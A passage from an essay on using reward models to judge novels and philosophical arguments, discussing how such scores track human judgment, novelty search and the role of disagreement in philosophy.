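A reward model is most useful for questions in the first column, if someone keeps checking its scores against people's judgments as the program improves. For questions in the second column, it can only make a forecast, and a program that relies too heavily on that forecast will discard novels like *Moby-Dick*, which was widely admired only decades after publication. A search could keep some low-scoring candidates and return to them later, as Lehman and Stanley recommend for stepping stones, but it would also keep many bad novels.

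Disagreement plays a different role in philosophy than in literature. Readers can prefer different novels without any of them being mistaken, so a program can write for each of them. But two philosophers who disagree about whether we have free will usually think that one of them is wrong. Much of what philosophy produces is the objections they raise against each other, and averaging their opinions would remove the reason to raise them.

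Philosophers can agree that an argument is good while rejecting its conclusion or disagreeing about what follows from it. Gettier's paper soon became famous, and people are still proposing different definitions of knowledge in response. A program might therefore score an argument by whether well-informed opponents have to change a premise or find a new reply. This score would not depend on agreement alone, but it would also reward an obscure argument that takes ten years to refute.
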